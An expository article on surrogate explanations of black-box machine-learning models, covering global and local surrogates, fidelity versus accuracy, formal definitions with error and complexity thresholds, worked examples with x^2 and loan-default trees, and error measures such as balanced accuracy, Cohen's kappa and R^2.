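# Global and local surrogate explanations of black-box models

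## What is a surrogate explanation of a black box?

A surrogate explanation is a simple model that imitates a complicated one closely enough that people can learn about the complicated model by reading the simple one. The complicated model might be a neural network that scores loan applications, and the simple one a decision tree with two or three questions. If the two nearly always give the same answer, a loan officer can learn something about how the network treats applicants by reading the tree, without looking inside the network. Surrogates belong to explainable AI, the branch of machine learning that tries to make models' outputs understandable to people. A global surrogate imitates the complicated model on all the inputs that matter for a task, while a local surrogate imitates it only near one input, usually to explain why that input got its output.

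Engineers also use the word "surrogate" for a fast approximation of a slow computer simulation. That kind of surrogate mainly has to run quickly and match the simulation closely. Many are Gaussian processes (a flexible statistical method for fitting curves) or neural networks, which are hard to understand without further analysis, according to the survey *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026). In explainable AI, people must be able to understand the surrogate itself, because its purpose is to explain the black box.

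### Functions, queries and black boxes

A trained model is a function that takes an input and returns an output. For a mortgage model, the input is a list of numbers, called features, such as the borrower's credit score, the unpaid balance, the interest rate and the number of days the borrower is behind on payments. The output is a label ("default" or "no default") or a probability. The usual notation is $f$ for the function, $x$ for an input and $f(x)$ for the output.

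People call such a function a black box for two reasons. One is that they cannot look inside it. *Understanding surrogate explanations* (Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues, 2021) uses the term for a function that a user can only query, by feeding in an input and observing the output. A bank that rents a scoring model from a supplier may well have only this query access. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey of 118 firms, found that outside suppliers provided a third of all AI applications. Some 46% of the firms using or planning to use AI reported only a partial understanding of the technology, largely because of those bought-in models.

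The other reason is that looking inside the model does not help. A deep neural network passes the features through many layers of weighted sums, each followed by a simple non-linear step. It may contain millions or billions of weights, hardly any of which stand for something a loan officer would recognise. Large collections of decision trees have the same problem in a milder form. A random forest trains hundreds of trees on random variations of the data and combines their votes, while gradient boosting adds trees one after another, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. A person can read one small tree but cannot work out the combined prediction of a thousand by reading them all. Gradient boosting alone made up 32% of the AI applications in the Bank of England survey, against 10% for transformers, the design behind large language models, so in finance a typical black box is at least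 as likely to be a large collection of trees as a deep network.

Surrogate methods handle both situations the same way, using only queries. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) calls such methods model-agnostic and lists as one advantage that they will also work on classifiers not yet invented. They also leave the black box unchanged, so it needs no retraining and loses no performance. *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* (Fossemò, Mignosi and colleagues, 2026) adds that querying can help when the original training data is no longer available, since the black box labels whatever inputs the investigator chooses.

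### A loan model and its imitation

In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Approaches*, Islam, Eberle and colleagues (2021) gave an example using data from Freddie Mac, the American company that buys mortgages from lenders. Their black box was a random forest that predicted whether a borrower would default, and they imitated it with a decision tree.

To build such an imitation, we first train the forest on past loans whose outcomes are known. We then run a set of loans through the forest, replace their true outcomes with its predictions, and train a small tree on the relabelled table. The relabelling makes the tree a surrogate. *A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning* (Burkart and Huber, 2020) describes the new table as the old inputs paired with the black box's outputs, $(x_1, f(x_1)), \dots, (x_n, f(x_n))$. In *ReasonX* (2026), a software tool that answers questions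 about decision trees, the same learning procedure produces both ordinary and surrogate trees, and only the column of labels changes.

Islam and colleagues also give a decision tree for predicting loan defaults that is small enough to remember. If the credit score is above 748, the tree predicts no default. Otherwise, it predicts default if the borrower is behind on payments and no default if not. They also list ten customers. Four have scores between 680 and 744, are behind on their payments, and defaulted. Five have scores of 749 or more, are up to date, and did not default. The remaining customer, number five, has a score of exactly 748 and is not behind, but defaulted, so the tree is wrong about this customer and right about the other nine.

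Suppose now that this tree is a surrogate for a forest that makes the same mistake about customer five. The tree then agrees with the forest on all ten customers, so its *fidelity*, or agreement with the black box, is 100%, while its *accuracy*, or agreement with what really happened, is 90%. Copying the forest's error makes the tree a better explanation, because a tree that got customer five right would be a worse description of the forest. If the forest had instead been right about customer five, the tree's accuracy would still be 90%, but its fidelity would also drop to 90%, and anyone reading the tree would miss whatever pattern led the forest to the right prediction.

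Accuracy and fidelity constrain each other only loosely. Take a black box with yes-or-no outputs that is right on a fraction $a$ of cases, and a surrogate that agrees with it on a fraction $\varphi$. Provided $a + \varphi$ is at least 1, the surrogate's own accuracy can lie anywhere between

$$a + \varphi - 1 \quad \text{and} \quad 1 - |a - \varphi|.$$

If a black box is right on 90% of inputs and its surrogate agrees with it on 90%, the surrogate's accuracy could be anywhere from 80% to 100%. It is 80% when the surrogate disagrees only where the black box is right, and 100% when every disagreement corrects one of the black box's errors. A surrogate's score on the true labels is therefore a poor guide to how well it describes the black box, and fidelity has to be measured separately. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) points out that explanations from LIME, the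 best-known local method, describe the surrogate, so a user has to know how closely the surrogate follows the original model near the input in question. The literature uses these terms inconsistently. Poyiadzi and colleagues, for instance, use both "accuracy" and "fidelity" to mean agreement with the black box.

Islam and colleagues accept that if a small tree does nearly as well as the forest, one could drop the forest. The usual argument for a surrogate is that a readable model trained directly on the data would lose too much accuracy, so the black box keeps making the predictions and the surrogate is there for people to read. Researchers disagree about how often that loss occurs. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has argued that it is often small or absent for tabular data with meaningful features, such as most loan data.

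### Models that people can read

Most surrogates are one of a few types of model. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) gives decision trees, rule lists and sparse linear models as examples.

A linear model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results:

$$T(x) = b_0 + b_1 x_1 + \dots + b_n x_n.$$

A linear surrogate is sparse if most of its weights are zero, so that only a few features remain. It is easy to read because one extra point of credit score changes the output by a fixed amount, whatever the other features are. This is also its main weakness, because it cannot represent a credit score that matters only for borrowers who are behind on their payments, unless somebody adds a combined feature by hand.

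A decision tree handles that kind of dependence well. Each borrower follows one path from the first question to a final answer, and that path is the reason for the answer. But trees are bad at representing gradual relationships. If risk falls smoothly as the credit score rises, a tree turns the decline into a series of steps, and a one-point change in the score, from 748 to 749, can flip the prediction.

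A rule list is an ordered series of if-then statements with a default at the end. The loan tree above becomes "if the credit score is 748 or less and the borrower is behind on payments, predict default; otherwise, predict no default." One can rewrite any tree this way. A less common choice is a small logic program. Fossemò and colleagues trained neural networks on people's tastes in recipes and imitated the networks with such programs. Each rule attaches a penalty to some property of a dish, and the dish with the lower total penalty is the preferred one.

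Models of all these types can be too complex to read. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that no user can understand a linear model in which hundreds or thousands of features contribute, even if every weight is shown. A tree twenty levels deep is just as hard to read. Readability also depends on the reader. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that specialists may be able to use a small Bayesian network (a diagram of how variables depend on each other, with probabilities), while a layperson would prefer a few weighted features. A definition of a surrogate explanation therefore needs a limit on complexity as well as a limit on error.

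### Which inputs the surrogate has to match

A surrogate's fidelity is measured on a particular set of inputs and can change a great deal with that set. For example, a borrower with a credit score of 820 who is 160 days behind is possible but rare, so a surrogate that is wrong only on such borrowers will agree with the black box on nearly every real application. The same surrogate may look poor on an evenly spaced grid of all possible combinations, because the grid gives unusual borrowers as much weight as ordinary ones. Poyiadzi and colleagues used such a grid for a toy example with two features but warned against it as a general practice.

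A probability distribution is the standard way to specify which inputs count and how much. It gives the chance that each kind of input occurs. For a global surrogate, the natural choice is the distribution of cases the black box will be used on. In practice, according to Burkart and Huber, people take the inputs from the training data or another sample that represents that distribution well. A global surrogate should be a simple model that agrees with the black box on the inputs relevant to the task.

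For a local surrogate one also needs a notion of nearness. The most familiar distance between two inputs $x$ and $z$ is the Euclidean one,

$$d(x, z) = \sqrt{(x_1 - z_1)^2 + \dots + (x_n - z_n)^2},$$

and the ball of radius $r$ around $x$ is the set of all inputs whose distance from $x$ is at most $r$. With two features it is a disc. The formula treats a difference of one in any feature as equally large, which is absurd for raw loan data: one point of credit score, on a scale from 300 to 850, is nothing, while one percentage point of interest is a lot of money. So practitioners normally rescale the features before measuring distances, and every choice of scale produces a different ball. For images or text, where the raw numbers mean little, they may prefer a distance that tracks meaning. The local aim is a simple model that agrees with the black box throughout the ball around one input. Outside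 the ball it may be as wrong as it likes.

Local surrogates are popular because a smaller region is easier to match. A neural network's boundary between "default" and "no default" may curve so much that no straight line follows it closely across all borrowers, yet a short stretch of it can look nearly straight. Poyiadzi and colleagues explain that a local surrogate can therefore have higher fidelity at the same complexity, or be simpler at the same fidelity. However, the explanation holds for fewer borrowers, and local findings don't combine simply into global ones. Ribeiro and colleagues note that a feature can matter a great deal across the whole population and not at all near one particular person, or the reverse.

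### Origins and present use

The idea is older than the current interest in explainable AI. In the early 1990s, researchers began extracting rules from trained neural networks to find out what the networks had learned. Some, such as Geoffrey Towell and Jude Shavlik, derived the rules from the network's weights. Others ignored the weights and used the network's outputs, which is now called the surrogate approach. The best-known system of this second kind is Trepan, which Mark Craven and Shavlik published in 1996. It grows a decision tree by querying the network.

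Twenty years later, Ribeiro and colleagues shifted attention from whole models to single predictions. Their method, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), fits a sparse linear model to the black box's outputs around one input. In one of their examples, a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" was right on 94% of the test posts, but LIME's explanation of one prediction showed that the prediction relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have no connection with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the "Atheism" class, so the classifier had learned a quirk of the collection that would be useless elsewhere. LIME now has so many variants that *Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025) surveys them to help practitioners choose.

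Besides surrogates, two other common kinds of explanation are feature attributions and counterfactuals. A feature attribution assigns each feature a share of one prediction, but doesn't provide a model that can be run on another borrower. A counterfactual is a change to the input that would flip the output, such as a credit score of 749 instead of 748.

How widely people use surrogates depends on where one draws the line between surrogates and attributions. SHAP is hard to classify. It uses the Shapley value, a formula from game theory, to split a prediction among the features. Its output is certainly an attribution, but Burkart and Huber class it as a local surrogate, while Islam and colleagues list it separately. If SHAP counts as a surrogate, surrogates are common in medical studies. Of the 36 in the April 2026 review *Explainable AI in healthcare*, about 21 used SHAP and about 11 used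 LIME, including some that used both.

If SHAP is excluded, surrogate explanations are much less common, and their use varies by field. In *Machine Learning for the Analysis of Healthy Lifestyle Data*, 21 of the 22 studies that applied an explanation method chose SHAP and one chose LIME. *Machine Learning in Palliative Care* covers 121 studies, 61 of which explained their models. Of these, 45 ranked features by importance, nine used SHAP and one used LIME, while global surrogates are not listed. A review of anaesthesia research, *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models*, suggests that LIME's instability may partly explain its low use, since two runs on the same patient can give materially different explanations. Finance is similar. In the Bank of England's 2024 survey, 81% of the firms using AI applied some explanation method, and the most popular were feature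 importance (72%) and Shapley values (64%).

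## When does a simple model count as an explanation?

Whether a simple model explains a black box depends on how closely the two must match, on which inputs they must match, and how simple the model must be. Fossemò and colleagues gave a short formal definition based on these conditions. They wrote it for logic programs, but it applies equally to trees, linear models and other surrogates. Some of its consequences conflict with what most people would expect of an explanation.

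### The definition, symbol by symbol

The black box computes a function $f: X \to Y$, where $X$ is the set of possible inputs and $Y$ the set of possible outputs. A surrogate $T$ comes from a *candidate class* $\mathcal{T}$, a set of models chosen in advance, such as all decision trees. The *region* $A$ is the part of $X$ where the surrogate has to match the black box. The error $L(T, f, A) \geq 0$ measures how badly $T$ imitates $f$ on $A$. The complexity $\Omega(T) \geq 0$ measures how hard $T$ is to read, for example by the depth of a tree or the number of rules in a list.

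A surrogate $T$ is an *approximation* of $f$ on $A$ if

$$L(T, f, A) \;\le\; \inf_{T' \in \mathcal{T}} L(T', f, A) + \varepsilon.$$

Here $T'$ runs through all the candidates, and "inf" (infimum) is the lowest error they can reach or get arbitrarily close to. The number $\varepsilon$, zero or more, is the *relative tolerance*: how much worse than the best candidate $T$ may be. An approximation is also an *explanation* if

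$$\Omega(T) \le \kappa,$$

where $\kappa$ is the *complexity threshold*, the largest complexity that still counts as readable.

Global and local explanations differ only in the region $A$. For a global explanation, $A$ is the set of inputs relevant to the task. For a local explanation of the output at one input $x^*$, $A$ is $B_r(x^*)$, the ball of radius $r$ around $x^*$.

Users must choose the candidate class, the region, the two measures and the two thresholds themselves. The definition also assumes that $T$ takes the same inputs as $f$. In LIME, Ribeiro and colleagues relax this assumption by letting the surrogate use a simplified version of the input, such as a list of which words a text contains, even if the classifier uses something less readable.

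### Imitating a curve with straight lines

To see how the definition behaves, suppose the black box takes a single number between −1 and 1 and returns its square, so $f(x) = x^2$. Nobody needs a surrogate for this function, but we can work out every quantity in the definition exactly. Let the candidates be piecewise-linear functions, whose graphs are chains of joined straight segments, and let $\Omega(T)$ be the number of segments. For the error, take the largest gap between surrogate and black box anywhere in the region:

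$$L(T, f, A) = \max_{x \in A} |T(x) - x^2|.$$

Start with one segment, on an interval with midpoint $c$ and half-width $r$. We can rewrite the curve as

$$x^2 = c^2 + 2c(x - c) + (x - c)^2.$$

The first two terms form a straight line, which the segment can match exactly. The remaining term, $(x-c)^2$, is 0 at the midpoint and $r^2$ at both ends. The best fit adds the constant $r^2/2$ to the line, which leaves the segment too high by $r^2/2$ in the middle and too low by the same amount at the ends.

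No other line does better. For any line, let $e_1$, $e_2$ and $e_3$ be the curve's height minus the line's height at the left end, the midpoint and the right end. The line's heights cancel out of $e_1 - 2e_2 + e_3$, so this sum always equals $2r^2$. If all three differences were smaller than $r^2/2$ in absolute value, the sum would be less than $2r^2$.

The error of a segment depends only on its width, so the best way to use $m$ segments is to make them equally wide. Each then has half-width $1/m$, and the worst-case error is

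$$\frac{1}{2m^2}.$$

| Segments | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest worst-case error | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.0556 | 0.0313 | 0.02 | 0.0139 | 0.0102 | 0.0078 |

If the candidate class doesn't limit the number of segments, the infimum of the error is 0, but no chain of segments reaches it. With $\varepsilon = 0$, nothing would then count as an approximation, which is one reason to allow some tolerance. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, eight segments are enough, while seven fall just short.

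Now suppose that readers can cope with at most five segments, so $\kappa = 5$. The best five-segment surrogate has an error of 0.02, twice the tolerance. Under these settings, $x^2$ has no explanation on the interval from −1 to 1, because no surrogate is both simple enough and accurate enough.

This happens because Fossemò and colleagues take the infimum over the whole candidate class before applying $\kappa$. A five-segment surrogate is therefore compared with surrogates of a thousand segments that nobody would read. They present the definition as an abstraction of LIME, but Ribeiro and colleagues describe the task as minimising the error while keeping the complexity low enough for people to understand. That amounts to searching only among readable models, and for $x^2$ this search returns the five-segment surrogate, with an error of 0.02.

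### The best candidate can be a poor imitation

The opposite problem appears if we restrict the candidate class to single straight lines. The lowest possible error is then 0.5, which the horizontal line $T(x) = 1/2$ achieves. This constant passes the test even with $\varepsilon = 0$ and $\kappa = 1$, so it counts as an explanation of $x^2$ under this test. But the black box's outputs only range from 0 to 1, and the constant is off by half that range at $x = 0$ and at both ends. A reader would conclude from it that the input makes no difference to the output.

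In words, Fossemò and colleagues describe an explanation as a simple model that approximates the black box "with high fidelity". Their formula guarantees less than that. We can split any surrogate's error into two parts:

$$L(T, f, A) \;=\; \underbrace{\inf_{T'} L(T', f, A)}_{\text{lowest error in the class}} \;+\; \underbrace{\Big(L(T, f, A) - \inf_{T'} L(T', f, A)\Big)}_{\text{excess, at most } \varepsilon}.$$

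The relative tolerance limits only the excess. The lowest error in the class can be as large as it likes.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper that treats explanations of neural networks as surrogate models, calls the lowest error in the class the *residual risk*. If it is high, no explanation in the class describes the system well. The paper recommends reporting the residual risk alongside the explanation. For the constant, this would mean stating that its predictions are off by up to 0.5 on outputs between 0 and 1 and that no straight line does better. Most readers would then know not to rely on the constant.

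Whether a surrogate counts as an explanation can also depend on the candidate class, so whoever picks the class has a good deal of influence over the result. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\kappa = 5$, the five-segment surrogate fails if the class contains chains of any length. If the class contains only chains of up to five segments, the lowest error is 0.02, the threshold rises to 0.03, and the same surrogate passes. (The best four-segment surrogate, at 0.0313, still narrowly fails.) *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* concedes that its own framework, in which researchers also name a class of admissible explanations, does not stop them from choosing a class that favours the explanation they prefer. Under the framework, researchers are meant to state their choice so that readers can treat it as an assumption and not a finding.

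The relative test is still useful for judging the algorithm that fits surrogates. Suppose the algorithm produces a tree that disagrees with a forest on 15% of borrowers. If the best tree of that size disagrees on 14%, the algorithm did well, and the remedy is a larger tree or another kind of model. If the best tree disagrees on 3%, the remedy is a better algorithm.

In practice, we usually don't know the lowest error. A three-point argument gives it for $x^2$, but for a neural network and a class of trees we would have to search the whole class or prove a bound. The lowest error is easy to find in the common case of trees with unlimited depth. Such a tree can give each input in a finite sample its own leaf, so the lowest error on that sample is zero, and the relative tolerance becomes a limit on the error itself.

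### Limiting the error itself

The obvious alternative is to require

$$L(T, f, A) \le \delta,$$

where $\delta$ is an *absolute tolerance*, the largest error allowed whatever the candidates can reach. The constant $1/2$ now fails for every $\delta$ below 0.5, and adding or removing other candidates makes no difference to whether a given surrogate passes.

In *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations*, Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2024) use a tolerance of this kind. They study black boxes with yes-or-no outputs and imitate them with decision trees built from a fixed set of simple questions. The error is the probability that the tree and the black box disagree on an input drawn from some distribution. For a given $\delta$, they ask how shallow a tree can be if its error is at most $\delta$.

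The definitions also require accuracy under every distribution, so nobody can get a good result by giving the difficult inputs little weight. A black box is *approximable* if, under every distribution and for every $\delta$ above zero, some finite tree is accurate enough. The tree may be of any depth and may differ between distributions. The black box is *uniformly interpretable* if the necessary depth also has a limit that depends on $\delta$ but not on the distribution.

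An example from Bressan and colleagues shows how much the absolute tolerance matters. The black box returns "yes" inside a ball in several dimensions and "no" outside it, and the tree may split on only one of the coordinates. Such a tree cannot separate two points that differ only in the other coordinates, so for some distributions its error stays above a fixed level at any depth. They conclude that splits on that one coordinate cannot approximate the ball. Under a relative tolerance, the best of these trees would pass despite its error.

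An absolute tolerance suits anyone who will use the surrogate to make decisions. An auditor who uses a small tree to judge how a bank's model treats applicants needs to know how often the tree misdescribes the model. If it does so too often, the tree is inadequate for the audit even if every other tree of that size is too.

An absolute tolerance does not guarantee that an explanation exists. With $\delta = 0.01$ and $\kappa = 5$, $x^2$ still has none on the full interval. But the user can see which changes would allow one: accepting an error of 0.02, reading eight segments instead of five, or asking about fewer inputs.

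### Changing the region

Asking about fewer inputs helps a great deal. Take the query $x^* = 0.5$ and the radius $r = 0.1$, so that the region runs from 0.4 to 0.6. The formula for a single segment gives the line

$$T(x) = x - 0.245,$$

with an error of $0.1^2/2 = 0.005$. One segment is now more accurate than eight were on the full interval. It passes with $\kappa = 1$ and $\delta = 0.01$, and also with $\varepsilon = 0$ if the candidates are single lines. It is informative too, since near 0.5 the output rises by about one unit for each unit of input.

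The constant $1/2$ was a global explanation when only lines were allowed, but it fits poorly here. At $x = 0.4$ the black box returns 0.16, so the constant is wrong by 0.34, 68 times the error of the best line. It would need a relative tolerance of at least 0.335 to count as a local explanation.

Ribeiro and colleagues remark that global fidelity would imply local fidelity. With a worst-case error and an absolute tolerance, this holds for any ball inside the global region, because the largest error on part of a region cannot exceed the largest error on the whole. With a relative tolerance it fails, because the surrogate is then compared with the best line on each region, and that line changes with the region. The best line on the full interval has an error of 0.5, while the best line on the small ball has an error of 0.005.

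Global fidelity can also fail to imply local fidelity under an absolute tolerance if the error is an average. A surrogate that errs only on rare borrowers, such as those with high scores and long arrears, can meet the global tolerance and still be wrong about everyone in the ball around one of them.

The constant fails locally because it averages over opposite trends that cancel over the whole interval. Around $x^* = -0.5$, the best line is $-x - 0.245$, which slopes down as steeply as the line around 0.5 slopes up.

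For the same reason, global explanations depend on which inputs are considered relevant. If people only use the black box on inputs from 0 to 1, the best single line is $x - 0.125$, with an error of 0.125. One user would then learn that the output grows with the input and another that the input doesn't matter, although both asked for the best straight-line explanation of the same black box. Both explanations are correct for their own regions, so each needs to be reported with its region.

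### How much error at a given complexity, and how much complexity at a given error

Both kinds of tolerance give a yes-or-no answer for fixed thresholds. Often it is more useful to see how the achievable error changes with the complexity. Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, defines a pair of functions for this. The first gives the lowest error that surrogates of complexity at most $\kappa$ can reach:

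$$e_f(\kappa) = \inf_{\Omega(T) \le \kappa} L(T, f, A).$$

The other gives the lowest complexity at which some surrogate keeps its error within $\delta$:

$$c_f(\delta) = \min\{\kappa : \text{some } T \text{ with } \Omega(T) \le \kappa \text{ has } L(T, f, A) \le \delta\}.$$

Rao measures complexity by the length in bits of the shortest computer program that computes the surrogate, known as its Kolmogorov complexity, but the two functions make sense for any measure. For $x^2$ on the full interval, with complexity counted in segments,

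$$e_f(\kappa) = \frac{1}{2\kappa^2} \qquad \text{and} \qquad c_f(\delta) = \left\lceil \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\delta}} \right\rceil,$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. Five segments give an error of 0.02, and an error of 0.01 takes eight segments.

Rao proves that the two functions carry the same information:

$$e_f(\kappa) \le \delta \quad \text{exactly when} \quad \kappa \ge c_f(\delta).$$

The result is almost trivial, because both sides normally mean that some surrogate has complexity at most $\kappa$ and error at most $\delta$. The exception is when surrogates of complexity at most $\kappa$ get arbitrarily close to an error of $\delta$ without reaching it, which makes the left side true and the right side false. This cannot happen with Rao's measure of complexity, because there are only $2^{k+1} - 1$ programs of at most $k$ bits, so each threshold admits finitely many surrogates and one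 of them must have the lowest error. It can't happen for the segments either, since we know the best chain for every $m$. With other classes and measures, we need to check.

The pair also determines whether an explanation exists under the original definition. If some readable surrogate attains $e_f(\kappa)$, an explanation exists exactly when $e_f(\kappa)$ is at most $\varepsilon$ above the lowest error in the whole class. For $x^2$ with unlimited segments, $\kappa = 5$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, no explanation exists because $e_f(\kappa)$ is 0.02 above the lowest error.

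Rao applies this to regulation. If a rule requires explanations with complexity at most $\kappa$ and error at most $\delta$, no explanation of a black box with $c_f(\delta) > \kappa$ can satisfy it. A rule for a whole industry has to be feasible for every model in it. A limit of eight segments and an error of 0.01 works for $x^2$ but not for $4x^2$, which needs fifteen segments because its errors are four times as large.

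For this reason Rao proposes requirements tied to a purpose. Each would specify the relevant inputs, the acceptable type of surrogate, the largest tolerable error and the largest acceptable complexity. This is close to Fossemò and colleagues' definition, but with an absolute tolerance instead of a relative one. Such a requirement can also be met with a much simpler surrogate than a uniform rule would need. For an error of 0.01, the surrogate needs one segment if the purpose involves only inputs between 0.4 and 0.6, but eight if it must cover the full interval.

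The choice of surrogate depends on whether its complexity or its error is fixed in advance. If a loan officer has room for five rules on a card, it makes sense to choose the surrogate with the lowest error that fits. This yields a surrogate whenever one is simple enough, even if it is inaccurate, so the card should also state its error. If a safety case requires an error below 1%, it makes sense to choose the simplest surrogate that meets that limit, but it may be too long to read, or no candidate may be accurate enough.

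Poyiadzi and colleagues also treat the size of the region, which they call coverage, as a quantity to fix or vary. In one formulation, they fix the region and look for the most accurate linear model with at most $k$ non-zero weights. In another, they fix the number of weights and examine how accuracy changes as the region grows. When a single line approximates $x^2$, an error of at most $\delta$ allows a radius of up to $\sqrt{2\delta}$, or about 0.14 for $\delta = 0.01$.

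### Adding error and complexity together

Ribeiro and colleagues wrote LIME's objective in yet another form, as a single sum to minimise:

$$L(T, f, A) + \Omega(T).$$

Each input's weight increases with its closeness to $x^*$, with no cutoff at a fixed radius. A gain in accuracy can outweigh the penalty for complexity. Error $L$ and complexity $\Omega$ come in different units, so it helps to write their sum as $L + \lambda\,\Omega$, where $\lambda$ is the reduction in error needed to offset one more unit of complexity.

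For $x^2$, a penalty of 0.01 per segment gives a total of 0.0713 for four segments, 0.07 for five and 0.0739 for six, so five segments give the lowest total. Any penalty between about 0.006 and 0.011 gives the same result. If $\Omega$ counts segments, the penalty in the formula is 1 per segment. A single line then has the lowest total, and the explanation is the useless constant.

We can obtain any number of segments by varying the penalty per segment, because each extra segment reduces the error by less than the one before. For every $m$, there is a penalty smaller than the error reduction from the $m$th segment but larger than the reduction from the next one. The reductions do not shrink this way for every black box.

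Suppose a forest predicts default exactly when a borrower's credit score is at most 748 and the borrower is behind on payments. Half of all borrowers have such a score, 20% are behind, and 12% are both. A tree with no splits that always predicts "no default" disagrees with the forest on 12% of borrowers. The best tree with one split predicts default for everyone who is behind, and disagrees on 8%. A tree that splits on both conditions always matches the forest. The first split therefore reduces disagreement by 4 percentage points, and the second reduces it by 8.

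If each level of depth adds a penalty of $\lambda$, the three trees have totals of $0.12$, $0.08 + \lambda$ and $2\lambda$. The one-question tree beats the empty tree only if $\lambda$ is below 0.04, and beats the two-question tree only if $\lambda$ is above 0.08. No value of $\lambda$ satisfies both conditions, so minimising the total never returns the one-question tree. Minimising error with a hard limit of one question does. Somebody with time for only one question would want that tree, since it makes a third fewer errors than the empty tree.

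This limitation is well known in multi-objective optimisation, the study of problems with several conflicting goals. An option is *Pareto-optimal* if no other option is better on one goal without being worse on another, and all three trees meet this definition. According to *ParetoChat* (2026), a weighted sum finds only the "supported" options, which lie on the outer boundary of the trade-off, and may miss others when the choices are discrete, as tree depths are. *Pseudoconvex Problems in Operational Decision Systems* (2026) notes that minimising one goal while putting hard limits on the others can find the missing options.

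Hard limits also have drawbacks. *Pareto Optimization or Cascaded Weighted Sum* (2022) points out that they take more computation, because finding each option requires solving several problems instead of one. *Solving Inverse Problems for Steady-State Equations using A Multiple Criteria Model* (2019) adds that the limits may rule out every solution, and that the result may be only weakly optimal, so another option could be just as good on one goal and better on the other. With a limit of three questions, for example, a search could return a perfect two-question tree with an unnecessary third question added. A second search, for the simplest surrogate that achieves the lowest error found, avoids this.

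In practice people often combine the two approaches. In their experiments, Ribeiro and colleagues set LIME's penalty to zero for surrogates that use at most $K$ words and to infinity for all others, which turns the sum back into a hard limit. Finding the exact optimum would take too long, so they choose the $K$ words with the lasso, a method that penalises the total size of the weights, and then refit the weights without that penalty. Fossemò and colleagues similarly use a learner that minimises program length plus a penalty for the examples the program gets wrong, with a limit of five rules. In their main experiments, where global fidelity was about 70%, they set no value for $\varepsilon$.

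A penalty is therefore mainly useful for searching, or for tracing out most of the trade-off between error and complexity before anyone has decided how complex the model can be. If the reader's capacity is known, it can be set as a hard limit, and nobody has to decide how many percentage points of error one more rule is worth.

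## How are error and complexity measured, and how are the limits chosen?

Common measures of error can rank the same two surrogates in opposite orders, and so can common measures of complexity. Limits on error and complexity are harder to justify because they depend on how much a reader can follow and on what happens when an explanation is wrong.

### Error when the outputs are labels

If the black box returns labels, the simplest error is the probability that the surrogate returns a different one:

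$$L(T, f, A) = P\big(T(x) \neq f(x)\big),$$

where $x$ comes from the chosen distribution over the region $A$. In practice we estimate it by counting disagreements on a sample. Subtracting it from 1 gives the raw agreement.

Raw agreement is misleading when the black box nearly always gives the same answer. Suppose a bank's model refuses 95% of applicants. A surrogate that refuses everyone agrees with the model 95% of the time, so it passes with an absolute error tolerance of 0.05, but it doesn't show what gets an applicant approved.

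For comparison, suppose the model approves 50 of 1,000 applicants. A second surrogate approves 40 of those 50, but also 60 of the 950 whom the model refuses.

| | Refuses everyone | Approves 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 95% | 93% |
| Agreement on applicants the model approves | 0% | 80% |
| Agreement on applicants the model refuses | 100% | 93.7% |
| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 86.8% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.5 |

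The second surrogate is plainly the better description, although its raw agreement is lower. The remedies in the other rows come from the evaluation of ordinary classifiers, and Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Random Forests*, list them among other measures. If approval counts as the positive answer, the second row is the true-positive rate (sensitivity) and the third is the true-negative rate (specificity). Balanced accuracy is the mean of the two. Cohen's kappa, which has nothing to do with the complexity threshold $\kappa$, corrects for chance:

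$$\frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the raw agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if the surrogate assigned the same number of approvals at random. For the second surrogate, $p_e$ is 86%, so its raw agreement of 93% is halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

These measures also have gaps. The model refuses 60 of the 100 applicants whom the second surrogate approves, so the surrogate's approvals are wrong more often than right. Balanced accuracy does not show this. It is safest to report all four counts, from which a reader can calculate any of the rates.

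### Error when the outputs are numbers

For a black box that returns a probability or a price, a common choice is the mean squared error, the average of $(f(x) - T(x))^2$. Squaring gives large gaps extra weight, so one gap of 0.5 counts as much as 25 gaps of 0.1. But the average does not show how the error is spread. A mean squared error of 0.01 can come from a gap of 0.1 on every input, or from a gap of 1 on one input in a hundred and a perfect match on the rest. The mean squared error also depends on the units, so 0.01 may be tiny for a house price and serious for a probability.

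The coefficient of determination, $R^2$, removes the units by comparing the surrogate with a constant. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, use it to measure local fidelity on $n$ samples around the query:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_{j=1}^n \big(f(x_j) - T(x_j)\big)^2}{\sum_{j=1}^n \big(f(x_j) - \bar f\,\big)^2},$$

where $\bar f$ is the black box's mean output on those samples. A perfect match scores 1. A surrogate no better than the constant $\bar f$ scores 0, and a worse one scores below zero.

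Because the denominator measures how much the black box varies, $R^2$ can be low for a surrogate that is almost exactly right. Take $f(x) = x^2$ again, with inputs spread evenly over a ball of radius $r$ around $c$. The least-squares line has a mean squared error of $4r^4/45$ wherever the ball is, but its $R^2$ is

$$\frac{15c^2}{15c^2 + r^2}.$$

With $r = 0.1$, the typical gap is about 0.003 around both $c = 0.5$ and $c = 0$, but $R^2$ is 0.997 around $c = 0.5$ and 0 around $c = 0$. The curve is nearly flat around $c = 0$, so the best line is a constant, which describes the curve well there. Rejecting every surrogate with a low $R^2$ would exclude this one, so it makes sense to report $R^2$ together with an error in the original units.

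For local surrogates, Ribeiro and colleagues weight each sample $z$ by its distance $D(x^*, z)$ from the query:

$$L = \sum_{z} e^{-D(x^*, z)^2/\sigma^2}\,\big(f(z) - T(z)\big)^2.$$

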